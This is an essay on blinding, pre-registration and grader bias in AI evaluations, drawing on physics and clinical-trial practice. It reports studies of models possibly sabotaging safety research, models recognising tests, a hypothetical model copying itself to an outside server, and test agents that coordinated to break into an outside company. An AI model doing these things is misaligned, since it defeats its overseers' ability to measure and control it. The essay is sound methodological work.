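Alignment evaluations leave more to the evaluator's judgement, because nobody has an answer key for sabotage. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models from Anthropic or OpenAI, including a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, would undermine safety research. Each model acted as a research assistant inside an AI company, with tasks such as helping to make an AI system less inclined to preserve itself, and could do the work badly on purpose.

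A second AI model, the evaluator, played the human user and invented the results of the assistant's actions. If the assistant refused or said it suspected a test, the evaluator could go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. One test could therefore produce several branches with different outcomes. Souly and colleagues measured each outcome on the last branch only, on any branch, and as an average over all branches.

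In an invented example, a model goes through four tests, and the table shows whether it mentions being tested.

| Test | Branches, in order | Last branch | Any branch | Average over branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes, yes, no | 0% | 100% | 67% |
| B | no | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| C | yes, no | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| D | no, yes | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| All four | | 25% | 75% | 42% |

The last branch tends to give the lowest rate because the evaluator goes back when it sees signs of suspicion. A team that wanted to report a low rate could have chosen that measure and defended it. Souly and colleagues explained all three measures. For sabotage, they used the strictest, counting a test if an AI grader had flagged any of its branches.

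The AI grader flagged a small share of the tests. Staff read a subset of the flagged transcripts and judged every one a false alarm, mostly because the assistant had given a reasonable justification for doing something less than ideal. Souly and colleagues say they can't completely rule out that some of it was sabotage. Reviewing only flagged transcripts can remove false alarms but can't find sabotage that the grader missed, so it can only lower the count. Similarly, checking only a model's failures on a coding test can only raise its score. Reviewers' expectations could also influence whether they find a justification reasonable. The team could not easily tune the grader because it had no confirmed case of sabotage to compare with.

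The team also had a choice about the evaluator's instructions, which gave finding misalignment as its ultimate goal. The evaluator sometimes pursued this goal where the team didn't want it to. For example, it turned a harmless task about improving a model's mathematics into one about training models to solve pupils' homework instead of teaching them, and the assistant sometimes refused the changed task. When the team removed the instruction to find misalignment for one group of ordinary research tasks, refusals fell for Claude Sonnet 4.5 but rose slightly for the Opus 4.5 version, so a researcher could not have relied on the change to push results in a chosen direction. Still, researchers can pass an expectation to an AI evaluator in a single sentence.

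Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage in any of the models, but they caution that a model might sabotage research only when confident that nobody would catch it. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes this harder to rule out. When asked, the Anthropic models could tell the sabotage tests from records of real use.

### Telling graders who wrote the answer

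Many tests now use one AI model to grade another's answers. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (Pardasani and Singh, 2026) examined whether these graders score an answer differently when told which model wrote it. Three models answered 58 questions, half factual and half about politics or preferences. Seven models then scored the stored answers twice, once without the name of the model that wrote them and once with it. No model scored its own answers.

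Naming the model that wrote an answer made almost no difference to scores on factual questions. The largest effect that Pardasani and Singh emphasise comes from a small group of political questions about the international contest over computer chips. On these, GLM 5.1, a Chinese model, scored the Indian model Sarvam M's answers 7 points higher when their source was named, and chance would produce a gap that large about 2.5% of the time (p = 0.025). Across all the political and preference questions, the gap for the same pairing was 2.7 points, which chance could easily explain (p = 0.12).

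Pardasani and Singh's evidence that names affect scores is weak. They report 36 comparisons across the two main categories, and three have p-values below 0.05. If names had no effect, about two would fall below 0.05 by chance, and 36 independent comparisons would produce at least one p-value as small as their lowest, 0.004, about 14% of the time. They did not correct for the number of tests, and some pairings cover only six or eight of the 29 questions in a category. The direction of the effect is also unclear, because their formula subtracts the score with the name from the score without it, yet they interpret a positive gap as a higher score with the name.

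Pardasani and Singh also had the kind of freedom in their analysis that blinding is meant to remove. They analysed the political questions first in small groups and then with the groups merged, and reported the significant results from both. They deliberately kept answers in which the models disagreed. A registered plan that named one comparison would have made the experiment much more informative.

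In earlier studies, graders gave higher scores to answers labelled as "refined" even when the answers had not changed, and ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own outputs higher than those of others. Hiding the author's name might not prevent this self-preference, because a model may recognise its own style or simply prefer it.

Pardasani and Singh did not test human graders. The closest evidence about people is Rosenthal's review of observers in psychology, which found that their recording errors tended to favour their own hypothesis. Grading an essay, or deciding whether an AI assistant had a good excuse, takes much more judgement than recording an event, so there is little reason to expect human graders to be less affected by what they know.

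## How an AI lab could blind its evaluations

AI researchers use the word "blind" for at least four arrangements. Each keeps a different secret, and each prevents a different error.

| Secret | Who must not know it | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| That a conversation is a test | The model | The model behaves differently from how it would in real use |
| The test questions | The model's developer | The developer trains or tunes the model on them |
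| Which model wrote an answer | The grader | The grader favours one model over another |
| The score | The analysts who are still choosing the method | The analysts steer the score towards the one they want |

An evaluation can keep its questions secret, hide the model's identity from the graders, or hide the score from the analysts until the analysis is fixed. Only the last is blind analysis in the physicists' sense. An evaluation can have any of these protections without the others. A test with secret questions may still have a grader who knows which company made the model, and an analyst who sees the scores from three scoring rules before choosing one.

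Hiding the test from the model is the hardest kind of blinding, because the staff can't achieve it by hiding information from one another. Evaluators can make their scenarios more realistic, but the Anthropic models that Souly and colleagues tested for sabotage could still tell the tests from real use when asked. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, even a blind team will measure the good behaviour accurately and draw the wrong conclusion from it. Blinding the staff doesn't prevent this error, just as it didn't prevent the error caused by OPERA's loose fibre.

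### Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot

Google DeepMind has tried to hide evaluation questions from the model's developer. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) explains that when outsiders test a company's model, one side usually has to take a risk. If the evaluators use the company's online service, the company receives their questions and could train on them, deliberately or by accident. If the company instead hands over the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, it risks losing its most valuable property. Contracts and promises not to keep logs help, but they depend on trust. The pilot, which Google DeepMind announced on 27 August 2026, aimed to spare both sides these risks.

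Both sides put their secrets into a secure enclave, a chip that encrypts its working memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, which uses them to sign messages that anyone can check against the manufacturer's certificates. When the enclave starts, it computes a hash of its software, a short string that changes if anyone alters the code, and signs the hash. Each side uploads its secrets only if the hash matches the one it expects.

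Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, the technical report, set out seven steps:

1. The company gathers its model's weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator gathers its questions and scoring code.
2. One of them rents an enclave from a cloud provider. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privilege.
3. Both ask the enclave for its signed fingerprint and check it.
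4. If their code has to fit together closely, they exchange mock versions of the model and the questions to practise on.
5. Each uploads its secrets and its code, with any confidential lines blacked out.
6. Each reviews and approves the other's code. Software confirms that the blacked-out lines use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.
7. The enclave runs the test and releases the result to one party or to both, as they have agreed.

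AVERI, an institute that audits AI systems, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models, with prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts ask for help with things such as weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and violent crime. They had been held in reserve, and no model had ever processed them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested the model with its own private prompts about harmful content in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the model's responses. OpenMined, the non-profit that makes PySyft, had run a trial with Anthropic and the British AI Safety Institute in 2024, but that trial used only public material, the old model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology data set.

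The pilot did not hide the score from the people who analysed it. AVERI's staff decrypted the model's answers and graded them, and they knew which model had written them because they were testing only one. Graders in that position could change a rule after reading the answers because they found it too harsh or too lenient. Trask and colleagues don't claim to prevent this. In this pilot, unlike in a drug trial, "double-blind" means that two organisations can't see each other's property.

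With a small change, the same procedure could hide the score. The parties choose who receives the result, so they could send it to an outsider to hold until the analysts had frozen their rules. Both sides must also approve any code before it runs, so an evaluator can't secretly rerun a revised test inside the enclave. In the pilot, though, people did the grading outside the enclave, where no such approval was required.

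The secrecy also had gaps, which Trask and colleagues disclose. An enclave protects its users only if the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer don't collude. In the pilot, Google was the cloud provider and also owned the model under test, and a Google service signed and verified the report of the enclave's fingerprint. The evaluators could not inspect everything, because some of Google's code for running Gemini was proprietary and the engineers judged it too much work to replace. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Google had little reason to cheat in a demonstration, but an evaluator running a high-stakes test would want a different company to supply the cloud.

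Trask and colleagues say that computing is no longer the main obstacle, with an overhead of under 5%. Legal agreements and code review took more effort. The pilot needed only one graphics chip, while the largest models would need a cluster.

### Plans registered in advance

A registered plan can commit evaluators to a method, which an enclave does not do. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, adapts pre-registration to AI testing. In its six phases, evaluators set goals, design the evaluation, write a project plan, collect the data, analyse it and draw conclusions. At the end of the planning phase, they deposit the plan in a time-stamped archive. Finally, they file a report alongside the plan and explain every departure from it.

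Evaluators can publish the plan or share it only with a review board or another trusted party, so a laboratory testing for weapons knowledge could register its methods without making them public. Carro and colleagues also suggest that a team could decide in advance which tests to use for tracking progress during development and which to keep for the finished model.

The protocol leaves room for experimenter's bias at one point. In the analysis phase, evaluators first look through the data for unexpected patterns and may then adjust their analysis plan. They can see the scores while they do this, so the scores could influence their choices, even though the final report will document those choices. A lab could prevent this by having a colleague shuffle the model names among the results for each task before the evaluators explore the data. The evaluators could still see which tasks were hard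 and how often runs crashed, but not which model was ahead.

Carro and colleagues illustrate the protocol with one hypothetical case and five existing studies, which they fitted to it afterwards. These examples are useful as templates, but they can't show whether following the protocol makes results less biased.

### Registering for the next model

A registered plan is also easy to fake when the model is already available, because a researcher can run the whole study in an afternoon, find the version that works and then register it. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose that researchers develop their method on existing models, register it together with a rule for which future models qualify, and then run the study on the first qualifying model that any company releases. Researchers can't tune their method on that model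 before registering because it doesn't exist yet.

This method was designed for studies that use a language model to measure something. For example, a researcher might ask a model to read people's food diaries and judge whether they ate less after some treatment. The answer depends on how the researcher words the question, how many diaries the model reads at once, and how much randomness the settings allow. A researcher who wants to show that the treatment worked can try different versions until one gives that result.

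Thomas and colleagues tested the remedy on two tasks with known answers. In one, models decided whether 100 peer reviews were written by AI. The reviews dated from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so the researchers took the true share to be zero. In the other, models judged which of two consecutive days in a food diary had fewer calories. No treatment had taken place, so the second day should have fewer calories about half the time. The researchers ran 11 versions of the method on 20 models from four companies, though some models gave no usable answers. They counted a result as manipulated if it passed a set threshold, then checked whether the same version also passed the threshold on the next model.

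| Task | True value | Bar for a manipulated result | Manipulated results | Failed to carry over to the next model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of reviews written by AI | 0% | 3% | 23 | 17 (74%) |
| Share of pairs in which the second day had fewer calories | 50% | 53% | 44 | 32 (73%) |

They also followed their own advice, registering the experiment on 25 March 2026, six days before the first qualifying model, xAI's Grok 4.20, came out. Of the seven results that had passed the threshold on the previous model, six failed to pass it on Grok 4.20.

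These figures overstate how much real manipulation the method stopped. With 100 diary pairs, a result would have to reach 59% to be statistically significant, and only 2 of the 184 usable results did. A model guessing at random would pass the 53% bar about 31% of the time. Versions that had passed on one model passed again on the next 27% of the time, hardly more than the 24% pass rate among all 184 results, which suggests that most of the "manipulated" diary results were luck.

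The results for the reviews were different. Only 12% of all results passed the bar, but 26% of those that passed once passed again on the next model. Some wordings and settings therefore had a real effect that carried over to the next model. The registered run is too small to settle much, and each of the two tasks had 100 yes-or-no questions.

The method has some strengths, however. When Thomas and colleagues built true differences into the diary data, the next model detected them about as often as a second measurement on the same model did. They also found that at least one version could still manipulate four of the six models released after their registration. A researcher who only waited for a newer model, without committing to a method, would gain much less protection.

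An AI company could apply blind analysis to its own models by registering a test while the next model is still in training. It can fix the grading rules, the threshold and the treatment of failed runs at that point. The prompts and the harness are harder to fix in advance, because those that suit the last model may bring out less of the new one's ability. Freezing the method guards against a false finding, which was the danger in the diary study. In a test for dangerous abilities, the risk is missing an ability the model has, and freezing the method too early can cause that.

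### Stripping names before grading

Gringras (2026) combined a registered plan with blinded grading in *Safety Under Scaffolding*. He tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and through three kinds of scaffold, software that makes a model work in several steps or check its own answers. The main analysis covers 60,112 scored answers. Two of the scaffolds changed the share of safe answers by less than one percentage point. The third, which splits each question into parts, lowered it by 7.3 points, at least partly because the parts usually left out the multiple-choice options.

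A program marked 80.7% of the answers against a key, which needs no blinding. The other 19.3% came from a benchmark that tests whether models refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. For these, software removed text that identified the model or the scaffold, and then Gemini 3 Flash, a Google AI model, judged the answers.

Hiding names did not make the judgements reliable. Gringras had another model, GPT-5.2, score a sample again and measured the agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was between 0.78 and 0.95 on the three benchmarks marked with an answer key, but only 0.49 on the one that Gemini judged. The two graders therefore agreed least on the answers that most needed a blind grader. Gemini also scored answers from another Google model, whose style it might prefer even with the name removed.

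The blinding covered the grader, but the analyst could still see the scores. One rule made the marking program take the last answer in a response instead of the first. It raised Llama 4's score on a bias test from 76.7% to 93.0% and made little difference to the other models. The rule is sensible, because Llama 4 often reasons at length before it answers. But analysts are most likely to look for such a fix when a score surprises them, so if they can see the scores, they may put more effort into finding fixes for some models than for others.

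The registered plan was useful because it left a record. Gringras lists nine departures from the plan and marks four as resolved. The others include a different statistical model, an additional AI model and an output limit set too low by mistake. He also found that the questions he had registered as a test of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, tested factual knowledge instead. He added proper sycophancy questions in an addendum and kept the old ones as a control.

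He also discloses that Claude Opus 4.6 did most of the work on the test software and was one of the six models tested. When he excluded Opus 4.6 from the results, the drop under the question-splitting scaffold shrank from 7.3 to 5.6 points. AI companies that use their own models to write their evaluations have the same problem, and hiding model names from the grader doesn't address it.

### A capability test with a freeze

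The following design is hypothetical. A company wants to know whether its new model can complete 40% of a set of hacking tasks, the level at which its policy requires stronger safeguards. It has 300 tasks that the model has not seen.

1. The team writes down the threshold, the scoring rule (one attempt per task) and how it will count crashed runs and runs in which the model cheats. It also agrees that the model counts as below the threshold only if the upper end of the margin of error is below 40%.
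2. A keyholder outside the team picks 200 tasks at random for practice and locks the other 100 away.
3. The team sets a budget for elicitation, for example 20 working days and a fixed amount of computing. It commits to spending all of it, whatever the scores look like.
4. The team improves its prompts, tools and harness on the practice tasks, with the scores in full view.
5. When the budget runs out, the team freezes everything. It gives the code and settings to the keyholder and deposits their fingerprint in a dated archive.
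6. The keyholder runs the frozen code once on the 100 held-out tasks, mixed with ten easy ones that earlier models always solved. The keyholder reports only the number of crashes and the results on the easy tasks, and the team may repair any fault that these reveal.
7. The keyholder reveals the score. The team publishes it with the practice score and a list of anything it changed afterwards.

The fixed budget deals with stopping bias, because a company that hopes for a low score can't give up early. The staff might still use their time poorly, so the company could give the work to people with no stake in the launch, or give an outside team the same budget and compare the results.

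Suppose the model solves 41% of the practice tasks and 34% of the held-out ones. Some of the gap is chance, and some of it comes from tuning the prompts to the practice tasks. The standard deviation of the held-out score is

√(0.34 × 0.66 ÷ 100) = 0.047, or 4.7 percentage points

The upper end of a one-sided 95% margin is about 42% (34 + 1.645 × 4.7), so the team can't report that the model is below the 40% threshold. An analyst who had seen the 34% before choosing a decision rule might simply have compared 34 with 40. To be reported as below the threshold under the stated rule, the model would need to score 32% or less on 100 held-out tasks, or 36% or less on 400. The team also has to plan for new tasks, because each reuse of the held-out set for a later model makes it a weaker test.

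The most serious objection to this design is that elicitation has no natural end, because people keep finding better ways to use a model long after its release. OpenAI tripled a score on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles by changing two settings. Suppose that a week after the unblinding, a colleague in the invented company finds a tool that raises the practice score from 41% to 60%. The frozen result of 34% is still a fair measurement of the old method, but it would be irresponsible to base a safety decision on it.

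Freezing the analysis separates the confirmatory result from later findings, just as a registered plan separates confirmatory from exploratory analysis. The company can also treat later findings differently depending on whether they raise or lower its estimate of the danger. If a model really completes a hacking task, it has the ability, however many prompts the staff tried and whatever they hoped to see. If it fails, the staff know only that those attempts didn't work. So the company could let any verified success raise its estimate at once, but accept a change that lowers it, such as leaving out a group of runs, only after a new blind test.

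This rule pushes errors towards caution, which suits a danger threshold. It would not suit advertising, where a company gains from a high score. For a claim that a new model writes better code than its rivals, the changes that raise the score are the ones that need a fresh blind test.

### An alignment test with coded transcripts

In another invented example, the company wants to know whether the new model sabotages research tasks more often than its current one. The main risk is in the grading, because someone has to decide whether bad work was deliberate.

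1. Both models go through the same 200 scenarios with the same instructions, which produces 400 transcripts.
2. A keyholder who will not grade anything adds 80 planted transcripts. In 40 of them, staff had told a model to sabotage the work. In the other 40, staff have checked the work and found it honest.
3. The keyholder removes names, dates and version numbers, gives every transcript its own random code, and shuffles them all.
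4. The graders write their rubric on a separate practice batch and then freeze it.
5. They judge all 480 transcripts. For each one they also guess which model wrote it.
6. The keyholder reveals the results for the planted transcripts only. If the graders caught fewer than 70% of the planted sabotage, they revise the rubric and start again with newly planted cases, still without seeing the comparison.
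7. The keyholder opens the code, and the team compares the two models.

Every transcript needs its own code. If transcripts were labelled only "model A" or "model B", the graders would soon form an opinion of each model, which would affect their later judgements.

Planted cases, like the false signals in LIGO's data, test whether the graders would recognise sabotage. Souly and colleagues could not check this because they had no confirmed example. Planted cases also let the team correct for the graders' mistakes. Suppose the results are as follows.

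| Transcripts | Number | Flagged as sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Planted sabotage | 40 | 32 (80%) |
| Planted honest work | 40 | 2 (5%) |
| Current model | 200 | 14 (7%) |
| New model | 200 | 22 (11%) |

Flagged transcripts include real cases that the graders caught and honest ones that they flagged by mistake, so

true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

This gives (7 − 5) ÷ (80 − 5) = 2.7% for the current model and (11 − 5) ÷ (80 − 5) = 8% for the new one. The new model's estimated rate is three times as high, but the evidence for a difference is weak. The flagged shares differ by 4 points, with a standard deviation of about 2.9, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in six. A 4-point gap would reach two standard deviations only with about 400 transcripts from each model. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain, since it rests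 on two transcripts. If it were 7%, the estimate for the current model would fall to zero.

The 80% catch rate is probably too optimistic as well, because a model told to sabotage its work is likely to do it more crudely than one that has decided to and wants to hide it. And if the new model is better than the current one at recognising tests, it may look better behaved for that reason alone.

### What a model's style gives away

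Removing a name does not always hide an identity. In *Epistemic Blinding*, Cuccarese (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude to rank genes as targets for cancer drugs using only the data in a table, once with the real names and once with codes such as "Gene_088". On average, 16% of the top 20 genes differed between the two rankings. For bowel cancer, Claude ranked the well-known gene KRAS first when it could see the names and fifth when it could not. With the names visible, it also mentioned existing drugs, which were not in the table. Some of the change in rankings may be ordinary variation between two runs of the same model, but the remark about drugs can only have come from what Claude already knew.

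Cuccarese also warns that the data can reveal an item's identity even when a code replaces its name. For example, a gene mutated in 42% of bowel cancers is almost certainly KRAS. He advises analysts to list such clues, then remove them or make them less precise.

Transcripts also contain clues to which model wrote them. Models differ in how long their answers are, how they lay out lists, and which phrases they overuse, so a grader who works with them every day may recognise one within a few lines. Another model could rewrite every transcript in a neutral style, but this might remove evidence, such as an odd hesitation or a vague excuse that may be the only sign of sabotage.

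A laboratory can use the guesses from step 5 to measure how well its blinding worked. With 400 transcripts from two models, a grader who can't tell them apart will guess right about 200 times, give or take 10. If the graders guess right 260 times, the codes have hidden much less than the team intended. The team can then look only at transcripts from the current model and check whether the graders flagged those they wrongly attributed to the new model more often than the rest. A difference would suggest that the graders' opinion of the new model had influenced them, but it would not prove this, since some might have guessed "new model" because the behaviour looked bad.

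### Judging transcripts one at a time

Klein and Roodman doubted that blinding could work where people judge events one by one, as graders of transcripts do. Graders read the whole conversation and know that each flag adds to the sabotage count.

Coded labels resolve the doubt when the evaluation compares two models. A physicist searching for a rare decay knows that discarding an odd event will lower the count, but a grader who sees only coded labels doesn't know whether flagging a suspicious transcript will count against the new model or the current one. She may be too lenient, but if she can't tell the models apart, her leniency will affect both in the same way. If she excuses half of all real cases of sabotage, both counts fall by half, and the new model still appears three times as bad as the current one.

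The codes don't help determine whether or how often a model commits sabotage. A grader who hopes the company's models are safe can find an innocent explanation for every transcript, whichever model wrote it. Planted cases limit this, because the keyholder will see if the grader also excuses the planted sabotage. But the check works only if the grader can't tell which transcripts are planted. If the staged sabotage is cruder than real sabotage, she could catch all of it and still explain away a subtle real case.

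A single alarming transcript is the hardest case because there may be nothing to compare it with. The company could mix it with planted transcripts and send the batch to outside graders who don't know that one of them caused concern. The graders would still judge it by eye, as Klein and Roodman feared, but they wouldn't know what the company hoped they would find.

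## The cost in speed and flexibility

Blinding takes time, and it can hide a discovery along with the answer or delay a warning. Sending one alarming transcript to outside graders, mixed with planted ones, would take days, and a company may have a launch date to meet or an incident to deal with. How serious these drawbacks are depends mostly on how much the team hides and for how long.

### Time

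Klein and Roodman say that blinding slowed the work in their examples only through extra checking, but they give no durations, and as advocates of blinding they may have underestimated the delay. Symmetry's *The facts and nothing but the facts*, an article about a workshop on blinding future sky surveys, reports that blind analyses are harder to design than open ones and take longer to finish. The workshop's participants also concluded that each experiment needs its own design, so a team can seldom reuse another's method unchanged. The psychology study that compared blinding with pre-registration found that both took about the same time, but it had no group that analysed the data openly.

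Some of the extra time goes into work that an open analysis should have included anyway. In the invented example where laboratories expected a value of 104, those that checked only surprising results checked two-thirds of their results. A blind laboratory would have to check every result, which is 50% more checking, but the published values would no longer be biased.

A blind analysis can also leave some checks until the end. The Dark Energy Survey team needed three rounds of blind fits before it looked at S8, whereas KTeV revealed its secret constant only a week before announcing its result. A week is enough if nothing goes wrong, but Klein and Roodman accept that some cross-checks are possible only after unblinding, when the team has the least time to deal with a fault. They recommend hiding only a narrow part of the analysis, so that few checks have to wait.

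Planted signals probably take the most time of any blinding method. Teams at LIGO and Virgo spent six months on the Big Dog before learning that it had been planted. According to Symmetry, time spent on fake data can feel like a waste to the scientists involved. The Big Dog did test the whole procedure for announcing a discovery, which an offset could not have done, but few projects have time for a rehearsal that long.

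Biased results waste time too. Klein and Roodman point out that a biased result may go uncorrected for years, mislead theorists, or lead physicists to build a new experiment to check it. They think the extra effort of blinding is generally worthwhile now that experiments are expensive and hard to repeat. By the same argument, blinding is worth less when anyone can repeat a test next week for a few hundred dollars.

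### Discoveries in the hidden part

Klein and Roodman take more seriously the objection that physicists find unexpected things only by exploring all their data. Their example is the pion decay that Burton Richter missed. Richter could see his data, but he overlooked the signal because an earlier limit had led him to expect a tiny one. Blinding doesn't cause that mistake, but it makes accidental discoveries harder.

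The usual remedy is an open subsample, a known fraction of the data that analysts may study in full before applying their method to the rest. It has to be large enough to show what the team might miss. Suppose an experiment would record one event if a decay happened once in a million times. If the real rate were one in 10,000, it would record about 100 events, and an open tenth of the data would contain about ten. An open sample of 0.5% would contain half an event on average, and none 61% of the time.

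Physicists have differed widely in how much of their data they look at before fixing the analysis. Klein and Roodman report that MiniBooNE opened 0.5% of its data. LIGO used 10% to tune an early search for bursts of gravitational waves and then discarded that part. NOMAD, a neutrino experiment, openly analysed its first run, which made up about 20% of all its data, and hid the signal region in the much larger run that followed.

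Opening a fraction f of the data to tune the cuts has a drawback whether the team later discards or keeps that part. If the team discards it, the random error grows by a factor of 1/√(1 − f). If the team keeps it, the cuts may still fit chance fluctuations in it. In Oser's simulation, mild tuning of the cuts added a false signal of 1.1σ. If tuning on the open part adds the same false signal there, the false signal in the full data is roughly 1.1√f σ.

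| Share of data opened | Increase in random error if the team discards it | False signal if the team keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.08σ |
| 10% | 5% | 0.35σ |
| 20% | 12% | 0.49σ |
| 30% | 20% | 0.60σ |

Klein and Roodman advise discarding the open part if it exceeds 30% of the data. That seems lenient, since the false signal of 0.35σ from keeping a 10% sample is already worse than the 5% larger error from discarding it. LIGO's choice looks better.

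The effect of losing data also depends on the measurement. In the Sudbury Neutrino Observatory's second phase, the systematic error was larger than the random one, so losing a tenth of the data would have raised the total error by only about 2%. In a search for a rare decay that finds no events in the signal region, the upper limit on the decay rate is inversely proportional to the amount of data, so losing a tenth weakens the limit by 11%.

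The open part must also resemble the rest. Klein and Roodman recommend choosing it at random and often enough to cover changes in the beam or the detector. They add that the open part alone protects only against cuts that fit chance fluctuations. An analyst who has studied a tenth of the data also has a rough answer, with a random error about three times that of the full data. She could still stop looking for mistakes when the result comes close to a value she likes, so a team making a precise measurement would also need a secret offset.

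A closed box did not suit the Large Underground Xenon experiment (LUX), which looked for dark matter particles in a tank of liquid xenon under a mile of rock. According to Symmetry, a few stray particles still reached the detector, and the scientists had to look at all their data to find and remove them. Colleagues outside the analysis therefore added fake events to the data and identified them only at the end. The analysts could study every event but spent some of their time on fake ones.

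Physicists searching for the Higgs boson explored their early data before blinding the analysis of later data. Data taken up to the end of 2011 showed hints of a bump at a mass of about 125 gigaelectronvolts. When new data came in, the physicists hid the masses around the bump, checked their model on the rest, and only then looked at the hidden masses, where they found the new particle. The earlier data had shown them which masses to hide, information that searches for new particles normally lack. This approach requires a second run of data, which a sky survey can't get because there is only one sky to observe.

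### Results that cannot wait

In a clinical trial, patients could die if the results stayed hidden until the end, because harm from a new drug might go unnoticed. But doctors who know the early results might recruit or treat patients differently, which would spoil the comparison. Many large trials therefore keep the investigators blind and have a data monitoring committee, independent of them, that sees the interim results and may advise stopping the trial.

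The committee needs stricter limits than a team that looks at the results once. Suppose a drug does nothing, and the committee compares the two groups each time another fifth of the patients has finished. If it declares an effect whenever the difference passes the usual 5% threshold, the risk of a false alarm is 5% after one look, about 8% after two and about 14% after five. The risk would be 23% (1 − 0.95⁵) if the five looks were independent, but each one includes all the earlier patients.

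Statisticians set a higher bar for early looks at the data. Under the common O'Brien-Fleming rule, a difference must reach about 4.6 standard deviations at the first of five looks, 3.2 at the second, 2.6 at the third, 2.3 at the fourth and 2.04 at the last. This keeps the total risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the last threshold is only slightly above the 1.96 required for a single look at the end.

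The Women's Health Initiative, an American research programme, used limits of this kind in a trial of combined oestrogen and progestin pills in 16,608 women past the menopause. The limit for harm required less evidence than the limit for benefit. In May 2002, after an average of 5.2 years out of a planned 8.5, the monitoring committee recommended stopping the trial because breast cancer had crossed the limit for harm and the overall risks exceeded the benefits. The investigators reported the results that July, years earlier than a fully blind trial would have allowed.

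An AI laboratory could protect its hidden scores in the same way. In the hacking test described earlier, blinding would delay a warning very little, because the practice scores stay visible and any verified success raises the estimate of danger at once. Blinding is riskier in the sabotage test, where the graders read transcripts labeled only by code and the comparison between the models stays sealed. If a transcript shows a model trying to copy itself to an outside server, the grader should send the transcript's code to the keyholder immediately. The keyholder can then identify the model and warn the staff responsible for it without telling the graders anything.

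A small committee could also see the comparison while the graders are still working. It would need limits set beforehand, but the limits for a warning need not be as strict as those for a published claim. If a false alarm only leads to another week of testing, a 14% risk of one may be acceptable. The same risk would be far too high for a company announcing that its new model is safer than the old one.

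Such a committee would have to be independent of the company. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets conditions for outside evaluators who work inside AI companies. The companies should not own or govern the evaluators' organisations, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on the evaluators' findings. The evaluators should keep full editorial control. These conditions would suit a monitoring committee too, although the letter is not about hidden scores.

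The letter also asks evaluators to be transparent about their findings, while a monitoring committee has to keep interim results to itself. Both demands can be met if the committee publishes what it saw, and when it saw it, after the unblinding. Independence may be harder to achieve. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes an imbalance of power between AI companies and outside evaluators, who have no uniform rules to protect them.

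### Less than a week with the model

Outside evaluators often have so little time that one extra step matters. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that their access ranges from none before release to more than 20 business days. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A sealed final run that took one day would use 5% of a 20-day evaluation but 20% of a five-day one.

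Before they get the model, evaluators can write the scoring rules, lock away the held-out tasks and test the blinding software on an older model, but they can't settle the prompts and tools until it arrives. A team with five days might reasonably spend all of them on elicitation, since wrongly concluding that a model lacks a dangerous ability is worse than reporting a slightly biased score. It should then present the score as exploratory.

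Charnock and colleagues say that a longer evaluation lets testers design methods for the particular model, find faults in them and run them again. But the developer has to assign staff to oversee the work, and the testing may interfere with the release date. They suggest that common standards would shorten the negotiations before each test, and that a company could appoint one person to coordinate it. They think these measures can probably keep the burden manageable, though they offer no measurements of it. Secure enclaves like those in Google DeepMind's pilot require all the parties to be online at the same time, which makes scheduling harder.

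Hiding scores can also make it harder to improve a model's safety. Patricia Paskov of AVERI, an institute that took part in the same pilot, described evaluation to NPR as a cycle of testing, fixing and testing again before a company decides on a release. Developers who can't see a score don't know whether their fix worked. They can run the cycle on open tasks and keep the hidden set for the release decision, but then the final score is based on fewer tasks.

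For an AI company that number is usually small. In the hacking test, the standard deviation was 4.7 points on the 100 held-out tasks and would have been 2.7 on all 300. Holding tasks out therefore made the final error 73% larger, whereas a physicist who discards a tenth of the data increases the error by 5%. Physicists can discard data more freely because a detector records many events, while experts may need days to write one realistic hacking task.

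The problem grows as tests become more complex. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that moving from a single model to a larger system, and then to several agents working together, adds more sources of variation to the final result. She called it "a mess." A company testing a group of agents would need more held-out tasks to get the same precision, and each task would cost more to build and run.

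### Watching agents at work

Staff can't postpone looking at what an AI agent does if it can do damage while they wait. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been exchanging messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI didn't trace it to its own agents until 20 July. Tracing it would have taken longer if OpenAI had sealed the agents' records until an analysis was fixed.

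Live monitoring and blind analysis can coexist if different people do them. Klein and Roodman would restrict live displays only in open-ended searches, if at all, because a strange event seen early can bias the later cuts. Staff who monitor AI agents are exposed to the same kind of bias all day. They should be free to stop a run at any time, but they should not write the grading rules or grade the transcripts, and they should record anything they tell the people who do.

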